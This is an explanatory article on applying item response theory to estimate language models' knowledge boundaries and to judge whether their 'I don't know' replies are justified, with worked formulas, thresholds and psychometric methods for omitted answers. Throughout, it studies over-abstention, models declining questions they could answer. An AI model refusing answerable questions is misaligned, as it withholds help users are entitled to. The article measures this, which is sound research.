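# Using item response theory to map where a language model's knowledge ends

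## Item response theory, knowledge boundaries and abstention

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. Testing organisations have used IRT for decades, in exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, and more recently researchers have begun to treat language models as the test-takers. A fitted IRT model can be used to estimate the probability that a test-taker would answer a question correctly, even if the test-taker left it blank. It might therefore help estimate whether a language model that replies "I don't know" would have answered correctly. No published study seems to have fitted an IRT model and then used it to grade such replies, but each step of the procedure has been studied separately.

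Benchmarks, the sets of questions used to compare models, often reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, checked popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade replies only as right or wrong, and typically count an abstention, a reply that declines to answer, as wrong. In their example, SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all the questions and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. The incentive is clearer on multiple-choice tests. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that blind guessing on MMLU, a widely used benchmark with four options per question, earns an average of a quarter of a point per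 question, while declining earns nothing.

Ravikumar concludes that such a benchmark cannot distinguish appropriate abstention from failure. It also cannot identify when a model declined a question it would have answered correctly.

### The response matrix

In an invented example, four models answer five questions, called items in IRT, about the birth years of famous and obscure composers. IRT works from their scores, which are 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

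| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose model B gave a wrong year for item 3 and replied "I don't know" to item 5. Both cells hold a 0, so a reader can't distinguish the wrong answer from the abstention using the table alone.

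*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, aims to replace ad hoc benchmarking with principled measurement. It starts from this kind of table, which it calls a response matrix. Real response matrices are far larger. The textbook lists one with 48 models and 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Many also have gaps. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows over time, only 88.8% of the cells have an entry because older models were never tested on the newer problems. An empty cell is not the same as a 0, and an analyst has to decide which to enter when a model abstains.

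### From the table to a probability

Accuracy, the row total divided by five, treats every item alike. The Rasch model, the simplest in the family, gives each item a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ (theta), and ties them to the chance P of a right answer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 0.5. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, P is 0.73, and when it is three units higher, P is 0.95. Suppose that a fit gives model B an ability of 0.5 and item 5 a difficulty of 1.5 (illustrative values; twenty cells are too few for a serious fit). The gap is −1, and P = 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27. By this estimate, model B would probably have got item 5 wrong had it tried. Because P is a probability, the item response model also allows for the odd result in the second column, where D got an item right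 that the generally better C missed.

The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook proves that, under the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability in a language model's row of responses. It makes no difference which items the model got right, so any three of the five would have given model B the same θ. If an analyst scores an abstention as 0, it therefore lowers the ability estimate exactly as a wrong answer would.

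Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Raising a to 2 lowers model B's chance on item 5 from 0.27 to 0.12. The same change would raise the chance for a model one unit *above* the difficulty from 0.73 to 0.88. Values of a are not always directly comparable between papers, because some formulas include an extra constant. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply a by 1.702, as many psychometricians do. With that constant, a discrimination of 1 would put model B at 0.15.

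Neither formula allows for luck. As ability falls, P sinks towards zero, whereas on a question with four options even a test-taker who knows nothing will be right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) therefore adds a lower asymptote c, the chance of success that remains at very low ability:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If item 5 had offered four birth years to choose from, c might be 0.25, and model B's chance of answering correctly would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.34. One interpretation of this formula is that the model knows the answer with probability 0.12 and otherwise guesses correctly with probability 0.25, which shows why its chance of being right can differ from its chance of knowing. Including c also changes what b means, because in the 3PL a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds more than half the time, here 62.5%.

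The three formulas give probabilities of 0.27, 0.12 and 0.34 for the same ability and difficulty. In a real analysis, changing the formula would also change the estimates of θ and b, which might narrow or widen the differences. An analyst has to choose a formula before using such a probability to judge an abstention.

The formulas come from two schools. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published his model in 1960, and his followers regard the clean separation of ability from difficulty as a precondition for any measurement. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed the versions with more parameters. *Psychometric Modeling with IRT*, a collection of teaching materials, describes their tradition as treating IRT mainly as a flexible set of tools for building efficient tests. When the data do not fit the model, a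 Rasch purist questions the items, while a follower of Lord adds a parameter. Researchers began using IRT to evaluate AI much later. Takayama and Shimizu list several earlier uses, including a comparison of humans and AI by Lalor and colleagues in 2016, the evaluation of models by Rodriguez and colleagues in 2021, and the selection of benchmark items by Maia Polo and colleagues in 2024.

### Fitting the model, and the missing zero

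We can't observe θ, a, b or c directly, so a computer estimates them by searching for the values that make the table most probable. It calculates the table's probability by taking P for each cell that contains 1 and 1 − P for each cell that contains 0, then multiplying the results. Takayama and Shimizu do this for language models by holding the item parameters fixed while they update the abilities, then holding the abilities fixed while they update the item parameters, and repeating until the estimates settle. They warn that the estimates may settle without being the best solution.

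Fitting the Rasch model to the invented table would mean estimating nine parameters (four abilities and five difficulties) from only twenty cells, and the 2PL would require fourteen.

The reference models are the models whose answers are used to estimate the item parameters. Once these are estimated, a new model can be added without refitting them, because its ability is the value that makes its answers most probable.

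The resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap θ − b unchanged, and therefore every probability too. In the 2PL, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. Briggs, in *Assumptions and Properties of IRT Models*, describes two conventions for fixing the scale, either setting the average item difficulty to zero or giving the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook compares the zero of ability to that of the Celsius scale, on which 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An ability of 0 therefore does not mean that a model knows nothing. If the abilities are centred, it means that the model is average among the reference models. Abilities from two separate fits are comparable only if the fits share some items or models that link the scales.

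### What the models assume

*Item Response Theory*, a methods guide from Columbia Public Health, lists four assumptions, each with a plain meaning. Whether language models satisfy them is an empirical question.

Unidimensionality means that one ability accounts for performance on all the items. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook gives the example of a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding. If a test mixes the two subjects, the model's estimated ability falls between the two, too low for mathematics and too high for coding. An "I don't know" on a mathematics question would then look more justified than it was.

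Local independence means that, once ability is fixed, success on one item carries no information about success on another. In schools, the usual violation is a group of questions on one reading passage, where a pupil who misunderstood the passage gets several wrong. Local independence can also fail for language models, even though they typically answer each benchmark question with no memory of the one before. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that two items can depend on something shared that the ability estimate leaves out. Suppose model B has a 0.27 chance of correctly answering each of two questions about the same obscure organist. Under local independence, the chance of getting both right is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.07. But if both answers depend on whether the training data contained the organist's biography, they will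 be right or wrong together, and the chance of getting both right is close to 0.27.

Monotonicity means that more ability never lowers the chance of success. A wrong answer key violates it. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook's examples of faulty benchmark items include questions whose key treats exponential depreciation as linear. A strong model that works out the true value is marked wrong, while a weaker one may make the same mistake as the key and be marked correct.

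Invariance means that an item has the same parameters for every group of test-takers. A question about a Finnish organist, for example, should be no easier for models trained on a great deal of Finnish text than for other models of the same overall ability. Briggs prefers to call invariance a property, since it holds if the item response model fits the data and fails if it does not. Research across languages relies heavily on invariance. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares models' access to cultural knowledge in different languages, assumes that translating a question does not change its difficulty. However, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that estimates of items' discrimination hardly agreed between languages. The average rank correlation was about 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement, both for MMLU and for MGSM, a set of mathematics problems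 in several languages. This result does not directly refute the assumption in *The Masked Advantage*, because it concerns discrimination (a) and that paper uses a Rasch model, which estimates only difficulty (b) for each item, but it does show that an item can behave differently in another language even when its content is the same.

### What a knowledge boundary is

The knowledge boundary of a language model is the division between the questions it can answer correctly from what it has learned and those it cannot. This definition is ambiguous because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a lenient criterion, counting a fact as inside the boundary if the model answers at least one wording correctly.

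The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides knowledge into four types. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it, of which a tester can try only some. The model succeeds on a pair if it gives the right answer a probability above some threshold. The examples in the table come from a version of the survey released in December 2024.

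| Type of knowledge | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Every wording tried succeeds | The model denies that the earth is flat, even after a passage of misinformation |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Some wording succeeds, but at least one of those tried fails | The misinformation persuades the model; a request to think step by step brings back the right answer |
| Model-specific unknown | No wording succeeds, though people know the answer | Asked who is US president after the 2024 election, the model names Joe Biden |
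| Model-agnostic unknown | People do not know the answer either | A question about the date on which Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars |

Defined broadly, the boundary separates prompt-sensitive known knowledge from model-specific unknown knowledge. Li and colleagues call this the parametric boundary because it concerns what the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contain. A tester sees the narrower outward boundary, which includes only the facts the model answers correctly with every wording tried.

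A response matrix usually has one wording per item. A 0 may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it knows the fact but this wording failed to elicit it. IRT fitted to such a matrix therefore describes performance on the questions as worded, and cannot by itself locate the boundary of the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

A further mismatch seems more serious. Li and colleagues treat the boundary as enclosing a set of facts, with each fact inside or outside, whereas in IRT it can only be a position on a line. In the Rasch model and the 2PL, a test-taker will probably get an item right if its difficulty is below the test-taker's ability, and wrong if it is above. Two language models that know equally many facts on the same Rasch test therefore have the same position, even if the facts are entirely different. IRT can estimate how hard a question has to be before a model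 of a given ability will probably fail. But it can predict whether the model has learned a particular fact, such as one organist's birth year, only as well as difficulty predicts knowledge.

### Three reasons to decline

A language model may decline a question because it lacks the knowledge, because the question has no answer, or because a policy forbids answering. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, builds its framework on the same division, under the headings of model knowledge, the query and human values. In this framework, any one of the three is enough to justify declining, and all of them count as abstention. Ravikumar keeps them apart, on the grounds that safety refusals belong in safety evaluations and would distort a capability score if included. The narrower usage is right for IRT, where an abstention is a reply that declines because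 the model does not know or is unsure.

Of the reasons a model might abstain, missing knowledge is the one IRT can address. The question has a right answer, so the reference models' answers show how difficult it is, and the abstaining model's answers to other questions show its ability. The difference between ability and difficulty gives the probability that the model would have answered correctly. Deciding whether the abstention was justified still requires a threshold for that probability.

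Questions without an answer offer no such starting point. Some have a false premise, such as the one about Armstrong on Mars, though that question fits a little oddly among things unknown to people, since people know it never happened. Others ask about things that do not exist, as all the questions in *PhantomBench* (2026) do. Its six core models often answered anyway. They invented something 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept means, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept exists.

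If such a question is added to a response matrix and only a substantive answer can count as right, every cell in its column is 0 and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its difficulty diverges to infinity. If declining counts as right, the difficulty can be estimated, but P becomes the probability that the model declines. An ability estimated from such items might reflect skill at spotting bad questions, or just a habit of declining. *PhantomBench* suggests that habit plays a part, since the models that abstained most on non-existent concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones.

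A language model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent because policy forbids it may still know the chemistry. Its ability could be far above the question's difficulty, with a fitted probability of a correct answer of 0.95. If the refusal were treated as an abstention, it would look like excessive caution, even though the developer intended it. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, the correct response on safety benchmarks is often a refusal. An analyst therefore has to use the text of the replies to separate refusals from abstentions before fitting the IRT model, because both appear as 0 in the response matrix.

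## How a fitted model would judge an abstention

Before judging an abstention, an analyst has to set a threshold, the lowest chance of being right at which the model should answer. A chance of 0.6 is plenty for a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose. The calculations below use invented parameter values and take IRT's assumptions as true, which is the most favourable case for the method.

### The answer threshold

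The threshold depends on what each kind of reply is worth. Say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ (lambda) points, and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p exceeds

t = λ / (1 + λ)

A model should answer when its chance of being right is above the answer threshold, t, and over-abstention means declining a question in that case. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the penalty λ is 1 and t is 0.5. A penalty of 3 raises t to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a 1970 paper by Chow for the optimality of this rule.

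Papers write the rule in different ways. Solving for the penalty gives λ = t / (1 − t), the form used in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes that benchmarks state t in their instructions. (Its list of examples pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shrinks the reward and the penalty together, while the version by Kalai and colleagues gives credit for abstaining and takes nothing off for errors. At t = 0.75 the three look like this:

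| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate* | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Dividing the first row by 4 gives the second, and adding 0.75 to every entry in the second gives the third. Neither step changes which reply has the higher expected score, so abstaining is the better choice in the same cases under all three.

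The response matrix does not determine t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but that this harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It therefore proposes thresholds that are explicit, even if somewhat arbitrary, which makes any verdict on an abstention somewhat arbitrary too. In the composers example, model B had a 0.27 chance of answering item 5 correctly under the Rasch model. Its abstention was justified at t = 0.5, but would count as over-abstention if the penalty for an error were less than 0.37 of a point. Ravikumar cites an index on which, even with a moderate penalty (λ = 1), only three of thirty-six models scored above zero. The other thirty-three would have done at least as well by declining every question.

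The rule refers to the actual chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scoring doesn't guarantee that a model knows that chance. Suppose a model's actual chance is 0.9, its own estimate is 0.6, and t is 0.75. Abstaining is correct given the model's estimate, but IRT would count it as over-abstention because the actual chance is above t. IRT doesn't measure the model's estimate, so it can't distinguish poor self-knowledge from a poor decision, or from insensitivity to the threshold, which Moon found to be common in small open models.

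### The boundary difficulty

With t fixed, the analyst can ask how hard a question must be before abstaining becomes the better choice. Under the 2PL, that is the difficulty at which P equals t. Taking the logarithm of the odds on both sides of P = t leaves

a(θ − b) = ln(t / (1 − t))

The right-hand side is called logit(t), and rearranging gives the boundary difficulty:

b* = θ − logit(t) / a

Since t / (1 − t) equals λ, the boundary b* is ln(λ) / a below the model's ability θ. When λ is 1, the logarithm is zero and b* equals θ. Heavier penalties move the boundary towards easier questions.

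Suppose a language model has ability 1, the items have discrimination 1.5, and t = 0.75. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.73. Subtracting that from the ability puts b* at about 0.27. Declining an easier item is over-abstention, while declining a harder one is justified. Raising t to 0.9 lowers b* to −0.46.

In the 2PL, discrimination varies by item, so each item has its own b*. If two questions both have difficulty 0 but the first has a discrimination of 1.5 and the second 0.5, this model's chance of success is 0.82 on the first and 0.62 on the second. It should have answered the first and was right to decline the second. A single point on the scale divides the questions worth answering from the rest only when all items share one discrimination, as in the Rasch model.

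The 3PL adds the lower asymptote c. Setting its formula equal to t and isolating the logistic part shows that t has to be replaced by (t − c) / (1 − c):

b* = θ − logit((t − c) / (1 − c)) / a

If the questions in the example have four options and c is 0.25, the replacement value is 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. Its logit is 0.69, which moves the boundary b* from 0.27 to about 0.54, although the model's ability is unchanged. On an item with difficulty 0.4, the model has a 0.71 chance of success without the options and a 0.78 chance with them. Abstaining on that item is therefore justified when the options are absent but counts as over-abstention when they are shown. If t is no higher than c, there is no boundary, because even a model that knows nothing should answer. With four options and blind guessing, that happens whenever the penalty for an error is a third of a point or less.

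So b* marks where answering becomes better than abstaining, which is not always where knowledge ends. An analyst interested in the knowledge boundary could discard c and compare only the logistic part with t, assuming that c reflects luck and the rest reflects knowledge.

### What c might stand for

That theory is open to objection. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook calls c a guessing parameter, but also "pseudo-chance". Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, define it more cautiously, as the chance that weaker models answer correctly for unintended reasons. They fit the 3PL to five benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model has to produce a number. A value of c well above zero on such an item could hardly come from picking an option at random.

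For a language model, the unintended reasons might include a clue in the wording of the options or an answer memorised from a leaked copy of the benchmark. The two need different treatment. A weak model that has memorised a composer's birth year from a leaked test does know the year, in the sense that it can recall it, so discarding c would discard that knowledge. A clue helps only while the options are shown, so a correct answer that relies on one is little evidence of what the model could answer without the options.

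Even if c really measures guessing, the 3PL gives it the same value for every test-taker on a given item, yet willingness to guess seems to be a trait of each language model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge as a propensity, separate from capability, and models it with a curve on which either too much or too little can cause failure. If the reference models guess freely and the model under examination doesn't, c describes the reference models' habits. It would still be a fair estimate of what a blind guess is worth, but only if the examined model would have guessed as well as they did. This may not matter much for verdicts about payoffs, but an analyst judging knowledge would do better with open questions, where c is more likely to be small.

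### Error in the ability estimate

θ is an estimate with a standard error, and because b* is θ minus a term that doesn't depend on θ, any error in θ moves b* by the same amount. A standard error of 0.3 gives a 95% margin of ±0.59, which puts the boundary in the 2PL example between −0.32 and 0.86. For an item with difficulty 0.27, the chance of success could then be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.88, so we can't safely judge an abstention at t = 0.75. Item difficulties are also estimates, and if this one has an independent standard error of 0.3, the margin for the item grows to ±0.83.

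Li and colleagues compute the standard error of an ability estimate as 1 divided by the square root of the total information in the items answered. In the 2PL, an item contributes a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability. With a discrimination of 1.5, it takes about 20 perfectly matched items to bring the standard error down to 0.3, but about 450 if all the items are three units too easy or too hard. ATLAS, the testing system that Li and colleagues built, therefore chooses each new item from the most informative ones left and stops once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 everyday situations to complete, ability estimates from 41 items differed on average by 0.157 from those based on the whole set.

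Halving the width of the band requires four times the information, and a margin of ±0.1 would take about 680 perfectly matched items. This figure also depends on the language model answering those items. Scoring its abstentions as wrong would lower θ, and therefore b*, so abstaining often would make more of its abstentions look justified.

### A chance for a class, or knowledge of one fact

Even if the analyst knew θ, a and b exactly and the 2PL model were correct, there would still be a problem with what P is a probability of.

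Suppose a fitted IRT model gives each of a hundred language models a 0.27 chance of correctly answering a question about one composer's birth year. Every model might be unsure and get the year right on 27 of every hundred attempts, or 27 models might have learned the year and always give it while the other 73 never do. If an analyst asks each model once, about 27 will answer correctly in either case, so the IRT model fits both cases equally well and gives the same estimates. But at t = 0.5, all hundred models should abstain in the first case, while the 27 that know the year should answer in the second.

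Psychometricians noticed this ambiguity long ago. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch assigns a probability of success to each encounter between one person and one item, which corresponds to the first case. Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* allows the probability to range either over persons or over persons and repetitions. Holland (1990) discusses the history of the two readings, under the names "stochastic subject" and random sampling. Examiners can usually accept either reading, because they want to know how able a candidate is and care little whether she knew the answer to a particular question. They also couldn't easily determine which reading is right by asking her the same question repeatedly, since she would remember it. A language model without memory between queries can answer the same question many times, so its own chance of success on an item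 is observable, as the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook points out. But a response matrix with one answer per cell doesn't contain that information.

Research on abstention often adopts the second reading. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) imagines an oracle that can tell which factual questions a model knows, and calls an abstention unnecessary if the model knows the answer and appropriate if it doesn't. The paper acknowledges that unnecessary abstentions can't be counted directly without the oracle, so it compares a model with its own earlier version instead. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B abstained on 0.9% of questions before it was trained to decline those it had got wrong, and on 28.8% afterwards. The earlier version had correctly answered nearly half of the questions that the trained version declined (13.4% of all questions). This comparison counts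 lucky guesses as knowledge. It also requires an earlier version that answered almost every question, and IRT would be most useful where no such version exists.

### How often the best verdict is wrong

If knowledge is all-or-none, IRT will misjudge some abstentions no matter how well it fits, and we can use the 2PL to calculate how many. Suppose the gap between ability and difficulty, x = θ − b, is spread evenly from −3 to 3 over the abstentions, and t is 0.5. Suppose also that, for any given gap, the language model is equally likely to know the answer whether or not it abstains.

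The best available verdict is "over-abstained" when x is positive and "justified" when it is negative. On an item where P is 0.8, the first verdict is correct if the model knew the fact and wrong if it didn't, so it is wrong 20% of the time. In general the chance of a wrong verdict is 1 − P for positive x and P for negative x. The two halves mirror each other, so averaging over the positive half is enough:

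error = (1/3) ∫₀³ dx / (1 + exp(ax)) = [ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−3a))] / (3a)

With a = 1 this is (0.6931 − 0.0486) / 3 = 0.2148, so the verdict is wrong on about 21% of items. With a = 2 it is (0.6931 − 0.0025) / 6 = 0.1151, or about 12%. Giving every abstention the same verdict regardless of difficulty would be wrong on half of them. Using difficulty therefore helps a good deal, but at a = 1 about one abstention in five is still misjudged, and collecting more reference models or items wouldn't change that. On the other reading of P, where every model has a 0.27 chance on each attempt, the error would be zero. Actual language models may well fall somewhere between, answering some questions reliably and others only with certain wordings.

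If a model either knows a fact or doesn't, its own chance of being right is 1 or 0, so it should answer every question it knows whether the answer threshold t is 0.5 or 0.75. An analyst who requires P to exceed 0.75 before calling an abstention a mistake will therefore accept many abstentions on facts that the model probably knew. The error rises to 26% at a = 1 and 14% at a = 2. Instead of using the model's t, the analyst should choose a cut-off based on how much worse it is to call a justified abstention a mistake than to miss a real mistake.

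Higher discrimination (a) reduces the error roughly in proportion to 1/a, and getting the error down to 5% would take a discrimination of about 4.6. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that the 2PL curve becomes a step as a grows without limit. At that extreme it is a Guttman scale, an older model in which anyone who succeeds on an item also succeeds on every easier one. *TopicResponse* (2016) describes the Rasch model as the stochastic counterpart of that scale. On a Guttman scale, difficulty would determine whether a model knew each fact. This would require language models to acquire facts in the same order, so that any model that knew the Finnish organist's birth year also knew every easier fact in the test.

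### Verdicts on single items and on rates

In theory, an analyst can still judge an abstention on a single item if the item is far from the boundary. At t = 0.5, b* equals θ, and keeping the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% or less requires a gap of at least ln(19) / a between ability and difficulty. With a = 1 the gap is 2.94, and only about 2% of the items in the spread used above qualify. With a = 2 it is 1.47, and about half qualify. For the model with an ability of 1 and items with a discrimination of 1.5, the required gap is 1.96. After adding the ±0.59 margin for error in θ, the analyst could judge items easier than −1.55 or harder than 3.55, but not those in between.

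The verdicts on easy items depend heavily on the assumption that abstaining gives no information beyond P about whether the language model knows the answer. Suppose P is 0.95 and the language model has good self-knowledge, declining 80% of the questions it can't answer but only 2% of those it can. For every thousand such items, it declines 40 that it doesn't know and 19 that it does. Two thirds of its abstentions are therefore justified, but an analyst who trusted P would judge them all unjustified. On hard items, the same self-knowledge makes a verdict of "justified" even more likely to be correct. Whether the theory can support a charge of over-abstention on a single easy question thus depends on the empirical question of whether language models decline according to their own knowledge or merely according to how hard a question is for models in general.

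The rate of over-abstention is easier to estimate. Adding up P over the declined questions would give the expected number known, but with the same bias. A better method is to add up P over all the questions and subtract the number answered correctly. Suppose a model is given 1,000 open questions, and its values of P add up to 600. It answers 700 of them, 560 correctly, and declines 300. If knowledge is all-or-none and none of the right answers was a lucky guess, the model should know about 600 of the facts and has shown that it knows 560. Around 40 of the 300 abstentions, or 13%, were therefore over-abstentions. If P averaged 0.4 over the declined questions, adding it up over those questions alone would have given 120. This method requires no assumption about why the model declined, but it does require an ability estimate from another source, such as a separate test that didn't offer the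 option to abstain.

The calculation also needs a very precise estimate of ability, θ. Chance errors on individual facts tend to cancel over many items, but an error in θ shifts every P in the same direction. With a discrimination of 1.5 and an average P(1 − P) of 0.2, an ability estimate that is 0.3 too high adds roughly 90 to the expected 600, more than double the 40 the analyst is trying to measure. If the separate test also has 1,000 items of the same kind, the standard error of θ falls to about 0.05, and the estimate becomes 40 ± 39. With 10,000 items in each test and the same proportions, it would be 400 ± 124 out of 3,000 abstentions, a rate between 9% and 17%. These margins assume local independence. If the facts a model knows come in clusters, the chance errors cancel less and the true margins are wider.

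## Evidence from exams: how to count unanswered questions

Often the only response matrix available comes from a test that allowed the model to abstain. How an analyst counts the abstentions can then change the conclusions drawn about them. Testing organisations have faced the same problem for decades, because pupils leave questions blank.

Psychometricians separate omitted items, which a pupil skips, from not-reached items, which the pupil doesn't get to before time runs out. Rose, von Davier and Nagengast (2016), in *Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models*, show that the two have different statistical properties and need different treatment. A language model's abstention is closest to an omission. A failed call to the model also leaves a gap, but for technical reasons. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats both failed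 calls and safety refusals as gaps that occur at random. That is plausible for a network fault, but not for a refusal, which depends on the question.

### Three treatments

The simplest method is to score an omitted answer as wrong. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, cite Frederic Lord's 1974 objection that this ignores the chance that the test-taker would have gotten the skipped item right. The method is accurate only if every omitted answer would have been wrong.

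An analyst can instead treat an omitted question as if it had never been asked, and estimate ability from the answered items alone. This works if, given the observed answers, whether a pupil skips a question doesn't depend on whether she would have got it right. If she skips the questions she doesn't know, that condition fails and the estimate of her ability is too high.

The third treatment models the omissions themselves. Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, developed the best-known version and tried it on a medical disability scale. Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010), in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, compared models of this kind with the two simpler treatments, using simulations and data from about 250,000 students in 30 OECD countries. Each test-taker has a second trait, ξ (xi),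 the tendency to omit, and each item has a second parameter, d, which is higher for items that people seldom skip. The chance P that an answer would be right still follows the 2PL, and the chance Q of an omission is

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − d)))

A cell holds a right answer with probability P(1 − Q), a wrong answer with probability (1 − P)(1 − Q), and an omission with probability Q.

P doesn't appear in the last of these, so an omission can affect the estimate of θ only indirectly, through the correlation between the two traits. If test-takers who skip many questions tend to be weak, the fit somewhat lowers their estimated ability. But the two-trait model assumes that, once θ and ξ are fixed, a test-taker is as likely to skip a question she would get right as one she would get wrong. This assumption is awkward for judging abstentions, because a language model with good self-knowledge would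 decline mainly the questions it would get wrong.

The correlation is also hard to estimate from a few language models. Among 2,616 Italian students who took a mathematics test in 2012, Pohl and Becker estimated it at −0.605. If an analyst observed −0.6 among eight language models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.92 to 0.18, even with both traits measured perfectly. Yet language models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, eight models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% on questions whose correct answer was among the options.

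### When each treatment goes wrong

Pohl and Becker tested the three treatments on simulated exams, where they knew the true abilities and the reasons for the omissions. In their first simulation 3,000 people took a 32-item test that followed the Rasch model, and the chance of an omission depended only on whether the answer would have been right. They repeated each condition 500 times. The table gives the average error in mean ability when people omitted 30% of the answers, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is 1.

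| Treatment | Omissions at random | People omit 15% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones | People omit only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | −0.74 | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| Dropped | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Two-trait model | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

All three treatments were biased in the middle column, which is probably the closest to a language model with imperfect self-knowledge. On an item where the true chance of success is 0.60, errors of that size would give an estimate of about 0.51 if omissions were scored as wrong and 0.70 if they were dropped or modelled. At an answer threshold of 0.65, the model should abstain, and the analyst would wrongly call this over-abstention only if omissions were dropped or modelled. At a threshold of 0.55, the model should answer, and the analyst would wrongly accept an abstention only if omissions were scored as wrong.

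In a second simulation, omissions depended on the tendency to omit but not on the hidden answer. There, the two-trait model's error in mean ability was 0.001, compared with 0.04 for dropping unanswered questions and −0.93 for scoring them as wrong. The two-trait model was biased again in a third simulation, where Pohl and Becker let omissions depend on both.

More seriously, an analyst may be unable to tell which case applies. Pohl and Becker built the second simulation from the values that the two-trait model had estimated in the first simulation, in the condition where people omitted only wrong answers. The two simulations used different mechanisms for omissions, but they produced similar fit statistics, similar disagreements among the three treatments, and nearly equal correlations between omissions (0.064 and 0.069). An analyst with either dataset couldn't have told whether the two-trait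 estimate of mean ability was almost exactly right or 0.93 too high.

The Italian data show the same difficulty in practice. Students omitted 11.7% of the answers, and estimated mean ability was −0.05 when omissions were scored as wrong, 0.17 when they were dropped, and 0.15 under the two-trait model. Harder items had more omissions and weaker students omitted more, so the omissions were clearly not random, but Pohl and Becker could not infer what had caused them. They recommend using pilot studies and theory, as well as the data, to decide how to treat omissions. With a language model, researchers can check more directly by asking the question again without the option to abstain.

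Abstentions can also make an item's difficulty impossible to estimate. If every model that would have got an item wrong declines to answer it, dropping the abstentions leaves only correct answers, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its difficulty goes to minus infinity. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* simulated this pattern by hiding all the wrong answers to some items. The standard software package mirt returned no estimates, even when the gaps were less severe.

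### Letting omission depend on the hidden answer

A more general model includes both scoring as wrong and the two-trait model as special cases. It goes back to Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, and adds one parameter, δ (delta), to the chance of an omission:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − d + δX)))

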